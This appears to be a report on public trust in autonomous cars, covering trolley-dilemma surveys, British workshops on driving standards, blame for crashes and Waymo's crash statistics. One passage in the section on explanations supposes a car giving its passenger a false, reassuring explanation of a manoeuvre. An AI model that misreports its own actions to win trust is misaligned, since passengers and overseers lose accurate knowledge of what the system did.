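An autonomous car that satisfies a regulator still needs people who will ride in it and share the street with it. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* describes trust as a willingness to rely on something under uncertainty. Too little trust leads people to reject an automated car, and too much leads them to rely on it when they shouldn't. Surveys measure how much people trust the car, but judging whether it deserves that trust requires other evidence, such as crash records and software audits.

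### Approving of a car but not buying it

The best-known surveys on this subject are in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. The six online surveys had 1,928 American participants in total. Participants earned 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, so they did not necessarily represent the country.

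In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. Most of them (76%) thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. A second survey of 451 people varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

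The third survey asked its 259 participants to imagine being in the car, some of them with a relative or a co-worker. In the wording that Lu and colleagues later gave to language models, "you" and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead, and the car can hit them or plunge into the river. People who imagined a relative beside them still leaned towards calling it moral to sacrifice the passengers. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

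In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want everyone else's car to minimise deaths but have a reason to ride in one that protects them.

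### How a rule could cost lives

A government could end the dilemma by requiring every car to minimise deaths. The fifth survey asked 376 people about such a law. They were more willing to impose it on software than on human drivers, but average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

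Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but could do harm by delaying a technology that prevents ordinary crashes. To gauge the possible harm roughly, suppose that automated cars would prevent 90% of American road deaths, or about 35,000 a year. Suppose also that the country had 275 crash dilemmas a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, and that a rule governing them saved two lives in each. The rule would save 550 lives a year, and delaying adoption of the cars by six days would cancel out one year's benefit.

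The argument depends on whether people's answers predict what they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their results reflect opinion at the start of a new public issue and may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) adds that such surveys may not adequately reflect real situations. Survey respondents may have just read about the death of someone's child, while a car salesperson would probably never mention crash dilemmas to a buyer.

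The market has also changed since 2015. Most people who use a driverless car today hail it for one trip, so they don't have to commit to its ethical programming for years. They could still avoid a company that advertised its willingness to sacrifice passengers, but they can't easily compare companies that don't discuss it.

### Whose point of view people take

Later studies also find that people protect themselves, but they show that people's answers change easily. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants judged dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and passengers the least. Support for the sacrifice grew in every group as the number of pedestrians rose, but the gap between passengers and the others never closed completely. Self-interest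 therefore affects people's moral judgments as well as what they would buy.

People may also answer differently when they have time to think. One of the experiments in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* had two passengers in the car and one pedestrian on the crossing. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4.3% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian when they answered intuitively, and 60.0% did when they deliberated. The experiment had 393 participants across six conditions, so each percentage comes from roughly 65 people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. People usually take their time buying a car, so quick survey answers may make buyers look more selfish than they would be.

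Other critics think the original surveys left out too much. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) suggests that people gave conflicting answers because they had limited information about the car that minimises deaths, and recommends describing its consequences in full. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths. Since cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, most journeys are solo. The reluctance to buy may therefore be strongest for family trips, though a parent choosing a car would probably have those trips in mind.

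In interviews for *All things equal*, eight experts on automated vehicles favoured pedestrians over the car's occupants because the occupants, unlike the pedestrians, had accepted the risk of travelling. Their view did not change when the interviewers raised the number of lives at stake or changed the victims' ages. One applied it even to children in the car, because their parents had chosen the journey.

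### What 84 people in Britain asked for

For the British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the villages around Acle in Norfolk. Each place had one group of drivers and one of non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty statistics and discussed whether the legal standard of a "careful and competent" human driver was good enough for automated cars.

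Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought the standard was reasonable, and afterwards 73% did. Participants accepted it only once they understood that it meant driving better than the average person. Some wanted a higher standard, such as that of an experienced driving instructor, and one rural non-driver wanted near perfection.

Part of the increase may be due to a chart of driving quality that the organisers showed participants, which placed "careful and competent" well above average. The researchers acknowledge that the chart may have won the standard more support than the words alone would have, and they stress that the sample was not representative.

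Ethical choices hardly came up in the workshops. The researchers' long list of what participants expected from an automated car includes "Manage moral decisions", from the Leicester drivers, but doesn't say what those decisions should be. Most other entries concern ordinary driving, such as braking in good time, coping with snow and not passing too close to cyclists. Because the workshops were about a driving standard, the lack of discussion of ethics is weak evidence that people don't care whom a car endangers. The list does suggest that they notice how everyday driving divides risk between road users, even if they don't describe it as ethics.

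When the organisers described a road incident, participants rarely accepted any excuse for it. They said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The public may therefore not believe a company that defends its car's choice by saying the crash was unavoidable.

### Who gets the blame

People often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents, according to earlier studies cited in *The Double Standard of Ownership*. This is unusual because in other settings they tend to blame artificial agents less than humans. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes research in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated car caused a crash than when a human driver did.

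When a person and a car share the driving and both make mistakes, people blame the person more, Awad and colleagues found in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame. In *That's just weird*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts, who thought that humans would ultimately be responsible for how cars behave in collisions. If so, a company that programs a moral weight into its cars should expect to be held responsible for the result.

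People can also assign blame before they know who was driving. After a Waymo car and a motorbike collided on London's Old Kent Road in June 2026, many users of the social network Bluesky treated a photograph of the scene as proof that automated cars are dangerous. O'Malley asked Waymo, which confirmed that a human specialist had been driving the car manually, but some users still doubted the statement.

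Headlines about two American crashes that summer named Waymo, although another car had started each crash. Waymo said that in Los Angeles in July, a car struck a woman pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Police said that in Dallas in August, a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

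Such news can affect trust whatever the cause of the crash. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites research in which reports of an automated car's accident lowered trust, especially among people who had favoured the technology. The London crash was evidence about a human driver, so it was not a good reason to trust the software less.

### Explanations and a say in the rule

In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed they would trust an automated car more if it could explain its actions, though people often predict their own feelings badly. When the 84 British participants were asked which single kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and only six chose clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk.

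In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) put 232 participants through simulated drives in which the car sometimes explained its actions incorrectly. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving ability, even though it drove the same whether or not its explanations were correct. The effect was stronger when more harm was possible.

A wrong explanation can therefore reduce people's trust even when the driving has not changed, and a convincing but false one could presumably raise it. In the street scene from the first section, the car might reassure its passenger by saying that it had moved right to keep the total risk low, when in fact its prediction software had overestimated the danger to the child.

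The explanations in these studies covered manoeuvres, not moral rules. An experiment with robots, *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, is a little more relevant because it measured moral trust separately from trust in the robot's performance. Explanations affected both, while making the robot's behaviour more predictable affected only trust in its performance. People may therefore want reasons before they trust a machine morally, even if it behaves consistently. *Goodness behind a wheel* suggests that building ethical settings into cars may foster public trust, but presents this as a possibility, not a finding.

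It is hard to find experiments that tell people a car's ethical rule and then measure their trust in it, or that test whether people accept a rule more readily when they helped choose it, which is one of the hopes behind voting systems and citizens' juries. The nearest evidence comes from the British workshops, where support for the standard nearly doubled after people discussed it. But Parliament had already set the standard, and no comparison group received the same information without the discussion.

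A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether people are more likely to accept a rule after voting on it. Researchers could let half the participants vote on how a car divides risk between cyclists and passengers, then tell everyone the same rule and compare how many in each half accept it. The most useful answers would come from people who had voted for a different rule, since a company would most need to persuade those who were outvoted, such as a cyclist outvoted by passengers.

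### What the robotaxi records show

Waymo has the largest published safety record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five urban areas, and counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. The table shows selected types of injury crash.

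| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The company also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

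The comparison is with all human drivers, but the British participants wanted cars to meet a higher standard. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If those drivers had half the average injury crash rate, the rate for Waymo's cars would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

Deaths are too rare to draw a separate conclusion about them. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 250 million miles to support one, and Waymo's has only just passed that distance. The comparison also leaves out freeways and snow, and it provides no evidence about the cars of Tesla, Zoox or Baidu.

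Waymo's safety figures have had less outside checking than it first appears. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports similar results from a peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles, including 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, cites the peer-reviewed work to support the company's figures, but he links to one of Waymo's own papers. Reviewers examined its methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. This is more scrutiny than a press release gets, but less than the independent certification that the British participants trusted most.

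### Wary people and safer cars

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May 2026 doubted the safety of robotaxis, and that only 5% had recently used one. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles without a recorded crash that seriously injured anyone. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance.

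Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who writes about safety, blames public distrust of autonomous vehicles on a double standard. He argues that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the vehicles with an idealised version of themselves. His main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff faster than the staff could reply, and some stopped at the dark intersections. The stalled cars made the news although they had injured nobody, while about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers.

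He is right that the coverage was out of proportion to the harm. But people were sensible to worry about the power cut, because many cars failed at once for the same reason. Human drivers rarely fail that way, and a crash rate per mile doesn't measure the risk of blocked streets in an emergency.

Not all of the unease is about safety. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reported that Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses, and no crash record will change that fear. In Texas, where driverless taxis already operate, a poll described in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) found that people support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. Someone can consistently believe that the cars are safer than human drivers and still want an outsider to check them.

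The crash record also provides little evidence of whom a car would protect, and Waymo's airbag figures come closest. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in the driver's own car was 95% lower for Waymo than for human drivers (0.05 per million miles against 1.06). The rate of crashes that set off only another vehicle's airbag, calculated by subtracting these from all airbag crashes, was 56% lower (0.24 against 0.55). People inside Waymo's cars therefore seem to have gained more than people in the vehicles they collided with.

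This doesn't show that the planner favours its passengers. In 34 of Waymo's roughly 80 airbag crashes, another driver ran into the back of its car. Waymo can do little to prevent these crashes, and in a rear-end crash the airbags usually go off in the car behind. But a planner that did favour passengers could produce similar figures. Cyclists in these cities have good evidence that a Waymo is less likely than a human driver to injure them, but almost no evidence about how much danger it would shift onto them to protect its passengers.
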